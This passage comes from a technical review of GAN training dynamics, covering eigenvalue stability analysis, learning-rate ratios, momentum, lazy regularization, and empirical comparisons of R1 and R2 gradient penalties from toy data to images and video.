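and rotation stops at γ = 2f'(0)/√τ. A faster discriminator therefore needs a weaker penalty to stop the rotation. The table uses the standard loss and γ = 0.3.

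| Ratio τ | Eigenvalues | Largest stable h | Steps per tenfold reduction at h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.15 ± 0.48i | 1.2 | about 165 |
| 4 | −0.6 ± 0.8i | 1.2 | about 40 |
| 8 | −1.2 ± 0.75i | 1.2 | about 19 |
| 16 | −1.07 and −3.73 | 0.54 | about 20 |
| 64 | −0.87 and −18.3 | 0.11 | about 25 |

While the eigenvalues are complex, the largest stable generator step is γ/f'(0)² regardless of τ, so raising τ speeds up convergence without requiring a smaller h. Above the critical ratio of about 11, the slow eigenvalue moves back towards −f'(0)²/γ ≈ −0.83, and the fast one limits the step size. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, observed this in simulations with the same penalty. Training converged faster at τ = 8 than at τ = 16, although it still rotated at τ = 8. With γ = 1, raising τ above 1 only slowed convergence.

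They also proved that the equilibria in Mescheder and colleagues' theorem 4.1 stay stable for every positive τ and γ. A change of units gives a short proof. Dividing the discriminator's deviation by √τ turns the Jacobian into

```
(    0       −√τ·Bᵀ )
(  √τ·B       −τQ   )
```

This has the form required by the block-matrix lemma, with coupling √τ·B and damping τQ, so all its eigenvalues have negative real parts.

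### Stable points that are not Nash equilibria

At other equilibria, the ratio can decide whether training is stable at all. Consider

```
J = ( 0.1   −0.5 )
    ( 0.5   −0.5 )
```

The upper left entry is −Lθθ, so Lθθ = −0.1 and the generator is at a local maximum of its own loss. The point is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, but the eigenvalues are −0.2 ± 0.4i, so training still converges to it if the steps are small enough.

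The point attracts training because the discriminator responds to the generator. With ψ fixed, a small movement of the generator lowers its loss, but after the discriminator adjusts to its best response, the loss is higher than before the movement. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that GANs should be analysed by comparing the loss before the movement with the loss after this response, because the goal is a generator that does well against a discriminator chosen in response to it. They call a point local minimax if the discriminator is at a local maximum of L and, whenever the generator moves slightly, some nearby discriminator brings L back to at least its old value.

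A strict local minimax point is an equilibrium where

Lψψ is negative definite, and S = Lθθ − Lθψ·Lψψ⁻¹·Lψθ is positive definite.

S is the curvature of the generator's loss when the discriminator keeps responding optimally. In the example, S = −0.1 + 0.5²/0.5 = 0.4, so this is a strict local minimax point.

With a learning-rate ratio τ, the trace of the Jacobian becomes 0.1 − 0.5τ and the determinant 0.2τ. If τ falls below 0.2, the trace turns positive and the point loses stability because the discriminator responds too slowly.

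A gradient penalty can also destabilize this equilibrium. If a penalty changes the last entry to −q, the determinant is 0.25 − 0.1q, which is negative when q exceeds 2.5. S also becomes negative, because the penalized discriminator responds too weakly to offset the generator's gain. No learning-rate ratio can restore stability, since τ multiplies the determinant without changing its sign. The equilibria of theorem 4.1 do not have this problem, because Lθθ is zero there and S = BᵀQ⁻¹B stays positive definite however strong the penalty is.

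Heusel and colleagues describe the limit of their training rule as a local Nash equilibrium, but their assumptions also allow limits that are not local Nash equilibria. Jin and colleagues give the example L = −θ² + 5θψ − ψ². For fixed θ, the discriminator converges to ψ = 5θ/2. If ψ stays equal to 5θ/2 as θ changes, the generator follows dθ/dt = −10.5θ and converges to 0. The limit θ = ψ = 0 is not a local Nash equilibrium, because θ = 0 is a local maximum of the generator's loss when ψ is fixed at 0.

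### Finite learning-rate ratios

As τ tends to infinity, the eigenvalues of J split into two groups. One group approaches the eigenvalues of −S, and the other grows like τ times the eigenvalues of Lψψ. Jin and colleagues showed that in this limit of an infinitely fast discriminator, all the eigenvalues have negative real parts exactly when the point is a strict local minimax point.

Fiez and Ratliff extended this result to finite ratios. If S and Lψψ are both invertible at an equilibrium, the equilibrium is strict local minimax if and only if it is stable for every τ above some finite τ*. They also proved that any equilibrium that is stable at τ = 1 but not strict local minimax becomes unstable above some finite ratio.

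The earlier example L = θ² + 2θψ + ψ²/2 illustrates the instability result. At its equilibrium, the discriminator is at a minimum of the objective it should maximize. The Jacobian's trace is −2 + τ, so training converges to this equilibrium when τ = 1 but not when τ > 2.

A point can also require a fast discriminator to be stable. One of Fiez and Ratliff's examples contains a pair of parameters with Lθθ = −1, Lψψ = −1/2 and a coupling of size 1. Here S = 1, so the condition holds, but the trace is 1 − τ/2, so the point is stable only for τ > 2.

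For larger matrices, τ* can be computed from the sums μᵢ + μⱼ of pairs of eigenvalues, including each eigenvalue paired with itself. When a complex-conjugate pair reaches the imaginary axis, its sum becomes zero. The product of all these sums is a polynomial in τ, and its largest positive root is τ*. If it has no positive root, τ* is zero and every ratio works.

The calculation requires the Jacobian at the equilibrium, which nobody knows before training. The theorem also does not rule out cycles away from the equilibrium, and it does not apply to the unpenalized Dirac-GAN, where Lψψ is zero. Determining whether trained GANs reach non-Nash points requires measurement.

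### Equilibria without discriminator curvature

The equilibrium of the unpenalized Dirac-GAN is a local minimax point but not a strict one, because the objective has no curvature in the discriminator's parameter there. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, found that gradient methods often fail at such degenerate points. *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (2026) shows that gradient descent-ascent can also fail to converge under Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) conditions, which make ordinary gradient descent converge exponentially.

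*Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, November 2026) proved local convergence for a modified method at many points where Lψψ is singular. The method adds an auxiliary copy φ that follows the discriminator's parameters ψ, and a term −s(ψ − φ) that pulls ψ back towards φ. At an equilibrium φ equals ψ, so the extra term vanishes and the equilibrium is unchanged. The generator and the copy both move more slowly than the discriminator.

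On the linearized Dirac-GAN, with c = f'(0), the eigenvalues of the three-variable system solve

μ³ + s(1 + 1/τ)μ² + (c²/τ)μ + c²s/τ² = 0,

with time measured in discriminator steps. The Routh–Hurwitz test gives stability for every positive s and τ. Like the generator average in self-distillation, the slow copy supplies the missing damping.

This gradient update alone could settle at points where the discriminator is not at a local maximum. To prevent this, each iteration also evaluates L at a random discriminator near the proposed one and switches to it if L is higher there by more than a margin that shrinks with the gradients. The method restarts with smaller search distances when necessary, and after finitely many restarts it converges exponentially.

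The theorem covers points where the discriminator's necessary response is at most proportional to the generator's movement and the full Hessian of L is invertible. The Dirac-GAN meets both conditions. Most neural networks violate the invertibility condition because they have surfaces of equivalent equilibria. The method also compares exact values of L, which cannot be computed from small batches of data.

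### Minibatch noise

In practice, training estimates both networks' gradients from small random batches. Heusel and colleagues, and Fiez and Ratliff, model the resulting error as noise with mean zero given the past. Both prove convergence for shrinking step sizes h_k with Σh_k infinite and Σh_k² finite, so that the steps can cover any distance while the accumulated noise stays bounded. Heusel and colleagues need the generator's learning rate to become vanishingly small relative to the discriminator's, whereas for Fiez and Ratliff a fixed ratio above τ* is enough.

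With a constant step size, training settles into a cloud around the equilibrium instead of converging to it. At a good equilibrium, the noise comes from the discriminator's gradient, because the discriminator is flat on the data and every sample gives the generator a gradient of zero. With one parameter per network, damping q in the discriminator and noise variance σ², the variance of the generator's position for small steps is about

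hσ²/(2q).

More damping therefore keeps the iterates closer to the equilibrium. In one example, the data are uniform on [−1, 1], the generator learns only the position, the discriminator is linear, D(x) = ψx, each batch has 64 real and 64 generated samples, and h = 0.1. The generator typically strays about 0.03 from the right position without a penalty, and about 0.011 with R1 at γ = 1.

If the updates only circle the equilibrium, as alternating updates do on the Dirac-GAN, the noise accumulates, and the average squared distance from the equilibrium grows in proportion to the number of steps.

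Optimistic updates damp noise, but as the step size h shrinks, the damping weakens as fast as the noise does. For a game with purely imaginary eigenvalues, the spread of the iterates around the equilibrium is therefore nearly independent of h, and only larger batches reduce it. In Daskalakis and colleagues' problem of learning a mean from data with variance 1, a batch of n samples gives an error of about 1/√n in each coordinate, or 0.14 for n = 50 and 0.07 for n = 200, the two batch sizes in their simulations. They also report that optimistic training stays stable as long as the batches are reasonably large.

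### Momentum and Adam

Momentum amplifies the outward drift. With coefficient β, a run of similar gradients moves the parameters as far as plain steps of size H = h/(1 − β) would. Expanding the equation for the multipliers at this effective step size shows that training follows

J − (H/2)·((1 + β)/(1 − β))·J²

to first order. The extra factor is 3 for β = 0.5 and 19 for β = 0.9. A gradient reflects where the parameters were when the network computed it, and in a rotating system old gradients point increasingly in the wrong direction.

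The smallest penalty that makes training locally stable therefore rises with momentum. On the Dirac-GAN with H = 0.1, simultaneous training needs γ > 0.025 without momentum, about 0.075 with β = 0.5 and about 0.40 with β = 0.9. Negative β weakens the drift but doesn't remove it when updates are simultaneous. These results are consistent with Gulrajani and colleagues' decision to switch off momentum in Adam.

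Adam also divides each parameter's update by the square root of its average squared gradient. If these averages stay constant, each parameter has its own learning rate. These separate rates cannot destabilize the equilibria of theorem 4.1 in continuous time, because the change of units that handles τ also works with a separate factor for each parameter, and the rescaled damping matrix is still positive definite. At equilibria where the generator's block is nonzero, unequal rates can change stability, as the examples with τ show.

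With exact gradients, Adam's averages of the squared gradients shrink as training approaches an equilibrium. This raises the effective step size until it exceeds the stability bound or the small constant in Adam's denominator limits it. Minibatch noise keeps the discriminator's averages from shrinking to zero, but the generator's gradient noise disappears at a good equilibrium, so the generator's effective learning rate would rise relative to the discriminator's. On the Dirac-GAN with R1, the largest stable generator step is γ/f'(0)² while the eigenvalues are complex, so a stronger penalty would let the generator's rate rise further before training becomes unstable.

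Heusel and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the average squared gradients are constant apart from noise. They then describe Adam as a heavy ball rolling with friction on a loss surface, and extend their two-time-scale result to it. The ball's energy decreases only if the force on it is the gradient of a single function. This is true for the discriminator while the generator is fixed, but not for two networks that learn at similar speeds. Fiez and Ratliff used RMSprop, which rescales gradients in a similar way, in their image experiments, and acknowledge that their theory does not strictly apply to it.

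## Eigenvalues measured in trained networks

A few studies have computed eigenvalues of the Jacobian from real GAN training runs. They found the rotation that the theory predicts, but also that training often ends at a saddle point of the generator's loss, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. The stability theorems for gradient penalties do not cover such points.

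### Computing the spectrum

For a small GAN, automatic differentiation gives the whole matrix J, and standard routines find all its eigenvalues. With N parameters, J has N² entries, and the time to compute the eigenvalues grows like N³. *Combating Mode Collapse in GAN training* (Durall, Chatzimichailidis and colleagues, 2020) gives the same scaling for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of one network's loss. The computation is manageable with a few thousand parameters, but with a million, storing J alone takes about 4 terabytes.

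For larger networks, the eigenvalues have to be computed without forming J. Differentiating the scalar vᵀu, with the vector u held fixed, takes only a few times as much computation as v itself. Mazumdar and colleagues note that this gives Jᵀu instead of Ju, but a matrix and its transpose have the same eigenvalues. If we repeatedly multiply a random vector by the matrix, the components whose eigenvalues are largest in modulus come to dominate. Iterative methods build on this to find the k eigenvalues of largest modulus.

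Such a search misses the small eigenvalues. In the Dirac-GAN with R1 at γ = 10, for example, the eigenvalues are −9.97 and −0.025, and a search for the one largest in magnitude would return only −9.97. The missed eigenvalues include those that make training slow, and some may be weakly unstable. Finding k eigenvalues with negative real parts therefore does not prove that an equilibrium is stable, although finding one with a positive real part does prove that it is unstable.

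Durall and colleagues instead use stochastic Lanczos quadrature to estimate the distribution of all the eigenvalues. The method replaces each eigenvalue with a narrow bell curve and sums the curves. It requires a symmetric matrix, so it works for each network's Hessian but not for J.

### Eight Gaussians on a circle

In *The Numerics of GANs*, Mescheder and colleagues measured eigenvalues of the Jacobian J to test consensus optimization, which penalizes the squared length of v. The training data came from eight Gaussians with standard deviation 0.01, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Each network had four hidden layers of 16 ReLU units. Together the networks had about 2,000 parameters, including biases, few enough to compute J in full. Training ran for 20,000 steps with RMSProp at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. The generator kept jumping between the Gaussians without the penalty, but converged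 smoothly to the target distribution with the penalty at γ = 10.

"The Numerics of GANs" plots the eigenvalues of the Jacobian before and after training with consensus optimization, for both the original vector field v and the penalized field. Near the end of training, most eigenvalues for the original field lay very close to the imaginary axis, and those for the penalized field lay farther to the left.

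The spectrum of the original field fits the weak damping calculated earlier for narrow data. The leftward shift of the eigenvalues under the penalty is weaker evidence, because the penalized Jacobian at an equilibrium is J − γJᵀJ, which can be calculated directly from J.

Any ReLU network of this kind has some zero eigenvalues at equilibrium. Doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so each of the 128 hidden units adds a direction of equivalent equilibria in which J has a zero eigenvalue. The penalty leaves these eigenvalues at zero, since Ju = 0 implies JᵀJu = 0. They are harmless, unlike the complex-conjugate pairs near the imaginary axis, which cause rotation and slow training.

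Mescheder and colleagues computed the Jacobian's eigenvalues with and without the penalty at the same parameters, which they assumed were near a Nash equilibrium. They reached these parameters using consensus optimization, while training without the penalty never settled. The experiment therefore does not compare a GAN trained with the penalty to one trained without it. The good samples make the assumption of a nearby Nash equilibrium plausible, but consensus optimization can also stabilize points that are not Nash equilibria.

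*Complex Momentum for Optimization in Games* (2021) gives the full spectrum of an even smaller GAN, with 337 discriminator parameters and 386 generator parameters, trained on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. At the end of training, many eigenvalues were close to real and only some were close to imaginary. Their sizes spanned several orders of magnitude, and their real parts had both signs. Many eigenvectors lay mostly within one network's parameters, which suggests that the two networks interact little in those directions. So not every small GAN has a spectrum concentrated near the imaginary axis. The positive real parts do not prove that an equilibrium was unstable, because training ended when the samples stopped improving, and v may not have been zero at that point.

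### Rotation on real images

In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) asked whether rotation also occurs on realistic data. They trained two GANs, one with the non-saturating loss and one with WGAN-GP, on each of three datasets: 10,000 numbers from a mixture of two Gaussians, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the small color photographs of CIFAR-10.

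For the mixture, both networks had a single hidden layer of 100 units, and each training step used all the data. Plain gradient descent did not converge, so they used the extragradient method. For the images, they used convolutional networks and trained with Adam and with ExtraAdam, which combines Adam with extragradient steps. They then examined the best-performing parameters, after checking that the gradients there were small.

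Their main tool, the path-angle, detects rotation without second derivatives. They took a straight line through parameter space from the initial parameters to a little past the final ones, and at each point on it computed the cosine of the angle between the vector field and the line.

If the equilibrium only attracts, v points forwards before the end of the line and backwards after it, so the cosine switches from 1 to −1. If the parameters only circle the equilibrium, v is almost perpendicular to most of the line and the cosine is near 0. But the line misses the equilibrium by a small distance, and v runs along the line at the closest point, so the cosine has a bump there.

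A single pair of eigenvalues −a ± ib shows both effects. In coordinates where the trajectories are circular spirals, suppose the line passes the equilibrium at distance δ. At a distance s beyond the closest point, the cosine is

−(as + bδ) / √((a² + b²)(s² + δ²)).

Far from the equilibrium, the cosine approaches a/√(a² + b²) on one side and its negative on the other. For a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, it switches from about 0.2 to −0.2, and near the equilibrium it briefly reaches −1. The values are much smaller in a real network, because the line runs mostly through directions outside any one pair's plane. The path-angle also covers only one line, so it can show rotation but not establish stability.

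Every GAN in the study showed the bump. In the GANs trained on images, the bump came with a change of sign, so the endpoints both attracted the parameters and rotated them. Berard and colleagues confirmed the rotation by computing the eigenvalues of J with an iterative method and finding large imaginary parts.

For WGAN-GP on the mixture, the bump appeared without a change of sign, and some eigenvalues were unstable. This is probably because the penalty coefficient in this run was only 0.001, compared with 10 on MNIST, and the Wasserstein loss itself adds no damping.

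### The closest comparison with and without a penalty

The complex eigenvalues were concentrated near the imaginary axis with the non-saturating loss, but tended to spread farther into the stable half of the plane with WGAN-GP. Berard and colleagues suggest that this difference might explain why WGAN-GP performed slightly better. (They define v with the opposite sign, so stable eigenvalues are on the right in their plots.)

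The gradient penalty plausibly caused the difference, since the Wasserstein loss alone should provide less damping than the standard loss. However, the loss function and learning rates also changed. WGAN-GP also uses a different penalty from R1, so the result does not directly test the theory of R1.

At most of the endpoints, all the computed eigenvalues had negative real parts. Adam reached such points less reliably than ExtraAdam. On CIFAR-10 with the non-saturating loss, for example, Adam ended at a point with unstable eigenvalues. The main results use only ExtraAdam, partly for this reason. Berard and colleagues also found that an unstable endpoint could perform about as well as a stable one.

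Berard and colleagues define the Jacobian of v without the learning rates, which further complicates the stability results because the ratio of these rates can determine stability when the generator's block is nonzero. On MNIST with the non-saturating loss, the generator's rate was four times the discriminator's.

### Saddle points instead of Nash equilibria

Berard and colleagues also computed the largest eigenvalues of each network's own Hessian. The method misses small eigenvalues, but a single clearly negative one rules out a minimum. They found the generator at a saddle point of its loss on every dataset and with both losses. On CIFAR-10 with the non-saturating loss, the discriminator was at a saddle point too. Training had therefore not reached local Nash equilibria, although the generators performed well.

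The earlier example had a stable equilibrium at a maximum of the generator's loss. Berard and colleagues construct one at a saddle point, using two generator parameters and one discriminator parameter. The generator can lower its loss by moving in one direction, but as it moves, the discriminator's response rotates the saddle until that direction increases the loss. The eigenvalues are −0.18 and −0.41 ± 3.27i, so training converges if the steps are small enough. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a saddle that rotates fast enough to keep the ball from rolling off.

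The eigenvalue criterion still holds, since it requires an equilibrium of v but not a Nash equilibrium. However, these findings limit the theorems that use it. In both the theorem of Nagarajan and Kolter and theorem 4.1 of Mescheder and colleagues, the generator's block of J is zero, so neither theorem applies where the generator's loss clearly curves downwards in some direction. Such curvature also rules out energy solutions, where the score rises in every direction off the data, because the generator's loss cannot curve downwards at those solutions.

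The convergence proof for consensus optimization does not apply at these saddle points as well. It requires uᵀJu ≤ 0 for every deviation u, but uᵀJu is positive when u changes only the generator's parameters, in a direction where the generator's loss curves downwards. The theory of R1 does not guarantee stability there either, and the earlier example of a stable non-Nash point shows that a strong penalty can make such a point unstable.

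The mismatch may arise because real generators cannot reproduce the data exactly, so the generator's loss need not be flat. A local Nash equilibrium may not even exist. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) shows this for some GAN games and proposes a different notion, the proximal equilibrium, which takes into account that the generator moves first and the discriminator responds.

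Wang, Zhang and Ba (2019), in *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally*, also prefer local minimax points to Nash equilibria for GANs, because the order of moves matters. A saddle point for the generator can still be local minimax. Checking whether it is requires the matrix S from the local minimax condition. S depends on the coupling between the networks, which their separate Hessians do not include. If the discriminator is also at a saddle point instead of a maximum, as on CIFAR-10, the point cannot be local minimax.

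### Curvature during training

Durall and colleagues trained GANs with the non-saturating loss on MNIST and three similar datasets of small grayscale images. On MNIST they too found the discriminator at a minimum of its loss and the generator at a saddle point.

They also tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalues of both networks during training. The two networks' eigenvalues rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.90. After about 25 epochs (passes through the data), the eigenvalues began to rise. Around the same time, the generators began producing fewer kinds of image (mode collapse), and their Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety, fell. This timing links high curvature to mode collapse but does not show which causes the other.

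A Hessian has only real eigenvalues, so these measurements contain no information about rotation. *Complex Momentum for Optimization in Games* reports, however, that the eigenvalues of the full Jacobian also grew during training. If every eigenvalue doubles, the bound 2a/(a² + b²) on the learning rate halves, so a rate that is stable early in training may later be too large.

Berard and colleagues found much larger Hessian eigenvalues in discriminators trained with the non-saturating loss than in those trained with WGAN-GP. This is compatible with the theory that R1 increases the discriminator's curvature, because the theory describes adding a penalty at a fixed equilibrium, whereas these discriminators ended training at different parameters. A penalty can add curvature at any given point and still lead training to a point where the discriminator is less sensitive to its parameters.

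### The missing test of R1

No published study appears to have measured the spectrum of J in trained networks with and without R1. Huang and colleagues derive the stability of their 2025 method from the formula for the Jacobian, not from measured eigenvalues. The Jacobian in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) describes how a diffusion model's denoised image depends on the noisy input, so it does not concern a game between two networks.

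In *Limited Memory LRSGA Optimizer to Competitive Optimization*, Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2025) compared Adam with their own optimizer, which corrects for rotation, in GAN training on MNIST. They recorded the parameters during training, projected them onto 40 dimensions, and fitted a matrix that maps each recorded state to the next, rather than differentiating v. At the learning rate that gave Adam its best images, the largest eigenvalue modulus of the fitted matrix was 1.48 for Adam and 1.06 for their optimizer.

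They interpret 1.48 as a sign of instability. At that rate, a deviation would grow tenfold in about six recorded steps, yet the losses in this run were almost as steady as with the other optimizer. The method also cannot clearly identify a stable run. If the parameters settle at a nonzero value, the fitted matrix must map that value to itself, so it has an eigenvalue of 1 however strongly the equilibrium attracts nearby parameters. The fitted eigenvalues also include the effect of the optimizer, so they are not eigenvalues of J.

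One could test R1 directly by training a GAN with the penalty and computing J at its endpoint with and without the penalty term. Only the discriminator's block of J would differ. If the endpoint is of the kind that theorem 4.1 describes, removing a moderate penalty should move the eigenvalues nearest the imaginary axis closer to it. Repeating the test for several values of γ would show whether too strong a penalty creates slow eigenvalues in deep networks, as it does in the Dirac-GAN. The test would need the eigenvalues with the largest real parts, because an eigenvalue of smaller modulus can be unstable even when those with the largest modulus are all stable.

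## Training results with and without penalties, from toy data to images

No study appears to have measured the Jacobian's spectrum with and without R1, so the evidence for R1 in real networks comes from training results. Researchers have compared these results on problems ranging from two-dimensional toy data to video. In most of the comparisons, something besides the penalty also differed, so the scores mean little without details of the experimental design.

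### Tests on toy data

Nagarajan and Kolter tested their penalty on the generator's loss, η‖∇ψL‖², on two problems known for mode collapse. The first was a mixture of eight Gaussians. With η = 0.5, the generated points soon spread over all eight clusters. An unrolled GAN with ten lookahead steps covered a few clusters first and the others gradually. The second was stacked MNIST, in which each image combines three random handwritten digits, so there are 1,000 kinds of image. They trained a convolutional GAN with and without the penalty and compared samples after 1, 4 and 20 epochs. They report a similar outcome, but they show only sample images and don't count the kinds of image that each generator produced.

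Mescheder and colleagues ran a more systematic test on four two-dimensional datasets. They compared five methods: no penalty, R1, R2, and WGAN-GP with one or five discriminator updates per generator update. Each network had four layers, with 8, 16 or 32 hidden units and one of two kinds of activation function, giving six architectures. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the generated and real distributions, which can be estimated directly in two dimensions. They averaged it over the last 10,000 of 50,000 iterations, so a generator that repeatedly moved away from the data would score worse than one that had settled.

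R1 and R2 performed about equally, and only slightly better than WGAN-GP or training without a penalty. The small gap may partly reflect the selection of settings, since only the one with the lowest distance was kept for each method and architecture. R1 and R2 each had 24 settings to choose from (two optimizers, four learning rates and three penalty strengths), while unpenalized training had only eight, which slightly favors the penalties. But keeping only the best run hides how often a method failed at other settings, which is where a stabilizing penalty should help most.

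### R1 on images

The differences were larger on images. On CIFAR-10, Mescheder and colleagues trained a small convolutional GAN with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and γ = 10. They plotted the Inception Score against computing time, so the comparison includes the extra time each penalty takes to compute. Training was stable with R1 and R2 and unstable without a penalty. However, they had removed batch normalization. If batch normalization helps unpenalized GANs reach full-rank solutions, as they suggest elsewhere, removing it put unpenalized training at a disadvantage.

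They then trained a single GAN on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet at 128×128 pixels. Without a penalty, this GAN soon suffered mode collapse. With R1, it trained stably for 500,000 iterations and reached an Inception Score of 30.2 ± 0.5. The usual Inception Score code computes the margin from subsets of one generator's images, so the margin does not measure variation between training runs.

R1 also gave higher scores than WGAN-GP in a separate comparison on ImageNet. That comparison used a slightly different setup from the one that produced the score of 30.2, so no WGAN-GP score is directly comparable to 30.2.

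To generate faces at 1024×1024 pixels, earlier work started with small images and added layers for higher resolutions during training. Mescheder and colleagues trained at full resolution from the start, with R1 and without the earlier work's other stabilizing techniques. Training again went well, although memory limited batches to 24 images.

The ImageNet and face models used a moving average of the generator's weights, with a decay of 0.999 per step. Such an average can hide rotation. On the Dirac-GAN with alternating updates and h = 0.1, the parameters circle the equilibrium at about 0.05 radians per step, but their moving average with this decay stays about 50 times closer to it. Samples from the averaged generator would look nearly perfect even though training never converges. The comparison with WGAN-GP on ImageNet did not use averaging, so it is more informative about the training itself.

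### Applying the penalty every few steps

StyleGAN2, an image generator from 2020 that later GANs often build on, also trains with R1. To save computation, it applies the penalty only once every several minibatches, a practice called lazy regularization.

With lazy regularization, no single Jacobian describes the training. Suppose that k − 1 steps without the penalty follow each step with it. If J is the Jacobian without the penalty and J_p the one with it, a full cycle of k simultaneous steps multiplies a small deviation by

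(I + hJ)^(k−1)·(I + hJ_p).

Training converges locally if every eigenvalue of this product has modulus below 1, even if the individual factors do not meet this condition. On the Dirac-GAN, for example, each unpenalized step moves the parameters away from the equilibrium, but the penalized step can more than offset this.

Multiplying the penalty by k keeps its average strength at γ. The table shows which values of γ stabilize the Dirac-GAN at h = 0.1.

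| Schedule | Stable range of γ |
|---|---|
| Strength γ at every step | 0.025 to 20 |
| Strength 8γ at every 8th step | 0.025 to 2.5 |
| Strength 16γ at every 16th step | 0.025 to 1.2 |
| Strength γ at every 8th step | 0.2 to 20 |

With a moderate penalty, the lazy schedule does not slow convergence here. At γ = 0.2, the distance shrinks tenfold in about 240 steps when the penalty acts every eighth step, and in about 260 when it acts at every step. With a strong penalty, the single large correction overshoots, and the upper limit on γ falls roughly in proportion to 1/k when the penalty acts every k steps.

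The product can also be unstable at every penalty strength. At h ≈ 0.83, eight steps rotate the Dirac-GAN's parameters by exactly half a circle. If the discriminator's slope is zero when a penalized step begins, the penalty has no effect. Eight steps later, when the next penalized step begins, the slope is zero again and the distance from the equilibrium has grown by a factor of 1.88. At the same step size, a penalty at every step stabilizes training for γ between 0.21 and 2.5. Real networks usually train with much smaller steps, but they also have many pairs of complex eigenvalues, and the penalty could fail to stabilize a pair that rotates fast enough for the same reason.

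Huang and colleagues applied R1 and R2 once every eight minibatches. This slightly worsened image quality on CIFAR-10 and on FFHQ, a dataset of face photographs. Training failed to converge on stacked MNIST and on several two-dimensional datasets, including a line, a circle and 25 Gaussians. They did not determine the cause but question whether the practice is mathematically sound.

### The relativistic loss with both penalties

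With the standard loss, the discriminator needs only one boundary between real and generated samples. The generator can move all its samples just across this boundary, even if they are then near only a few kinds of real image. *The relativistic discriminator* (2018) proposed scoring real and generated samples relative to each other. Huang and colleagues use the paired version, which scores each generated sample against a particular real one. They cite a theoretical result that this loss has no local minima at which the generator misses part of the data. That result concerns the shape of the loss and does not show that gradient descent reaches a good solution.

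Their extension of theorem 4.1 shows that R1 or R2 gives local convergence with the relativistic loss. Adding a constant to D does not change this loss, so the discriminator at equilibrium may have any constant value on the data. In the discriminator's block of J, the covariance of ∇ψD over real samples replaces K_DD, the average of ∇ψD ∇ψDᵀ. The covariance leaves out the contribution of the average of ∇ψD, so at the same equilibrium the relativistic loss can damp the discriminator less than the standard loss does, but never more. For the Dirac-GAN with D(x) = ψeˣ and no penalty, the standard loss gives the eigenvalues −0.25 ± 0.43i. The relativistic loss gives ±0.5i, because the covariance is zero with a single data point. The relativistic loss therefore depends more on the gradient penalty for damping.

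Huang and colleagues compared losses and penalties on stacked MNIST, using small networks without normalization layers. They used a pretrained classifier to count the kinds of image each generator produced. The KL divergence in the table measures how unevenly the generator spreads its samples over the 1,000 kinds; it is zero when the spread is perfectly even.

| Loss | Penalties | Kinds of image | KL divergence |
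|---|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Standard | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic | R1 only | diverged | – |
| Standard | R1 only | diverged | – |

In these runs, whether training worked depended on the penalties, while the loss determined how much of the data the generator covered. The discriminator's slope on generated samples exploded in every run that diverged.

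The local theory does not explain why R1 alone failed. Near an equilibrium where the generator matches the data, adding R2 doubles the damping, and so does doubling γ. Yet changing γ from 0.1 to 100 did not stabilize training with R1 alone. The cause probably lies early in training, when generated samples are far from the real ones and R1 hardly constrains the discriminator near the generated samples. The experiment did not include R2 alone, so it does not show whether both penalties are necessary. R1 alone also does not fail with every architecture. In the same paper's later comparison, StyleGAN2, which uses R1 without R2, generates 940 of the 1,000 kinds.

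The paper also shows how much of the final image quality comes from the loss. The researchers removed most of StyleGAN2's special features and then rebuilt the model in stages, training each version on five million real face images. FID, for which lower is better, changed as follows:

| Version | FID on FFHQ at 256×256 |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Special features removed, R1 kept | 12.46 |
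| Relativistic loss with R1 and R2 | 11.65 |
| Modernized architecture as well | 7.05 |

The new loss accounts for 0.8 of the 5.4 points gained after the features were removed, and the new architecture accounts for the rest. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made the new architecture usable. They did not test this directly by training the modernized face model with the old loss.

With longer training, the final model, R3GAN, reached an FID of 2.75 on these faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64×64, it reached 2.09 while generating each image in one step, slightly better than the 2.23 of EDM, a diffusion model that needed 79 steps. The paper gives no error bars, because a single training run can take days or weeks.

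The final penalty strength γ was 3,000 times larger on the 256×256 faces (15) than on CIFAR-10 (0.005). This fits the earlier observation that the critical penalty depends on the scale of the data and on how the parameters affect the slopes. In each case γ started ten times higher and fell during the first tenth or fifth of training. Huang and colleagues chose the high initial value because a strong penalty smooths the two distributions while they are still far apart. They therefore tuned the penalty partly for an early phase of training, which the eigenvalues at equilibrium do not describe.

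### Approximating R1 in very large networks

Exact R1 is hard to use in large transformers, because several of the software tools that make their training affordable do not support differentiating a gradient again. Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, replaced it with a penalty that compares the discriminator's scores for a real sample with and without a little noise:

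λ·E[(D(x) − D(x + σε))²],

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. If D slopes steeply at x, the noise changes the score and the penalty is large.

On the Dirac-GAN this penalty is exactly R1. Since D(x) = ψx, the two scores differ by ψσε. The average of ε² is 1, so the penalty equals λσ²ψ². R1 is (γ/2)ψ², and the two agree when

γ = 2λσ².

Unlike instance noise, this penalty does not rely on the curvature of the loss, so it works with the Wasserstein loss as well.

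Lin and colleagues used λ = 100, with σ = 0.01 for images and σ = 0.1 for videos. If σ is a standard deviation, as in the formula above, then γ is 0.02 for images and 2 for videos. But they call σ a variance, in which case γ = 2λσ, which gives 2 for images and 20 for videos.

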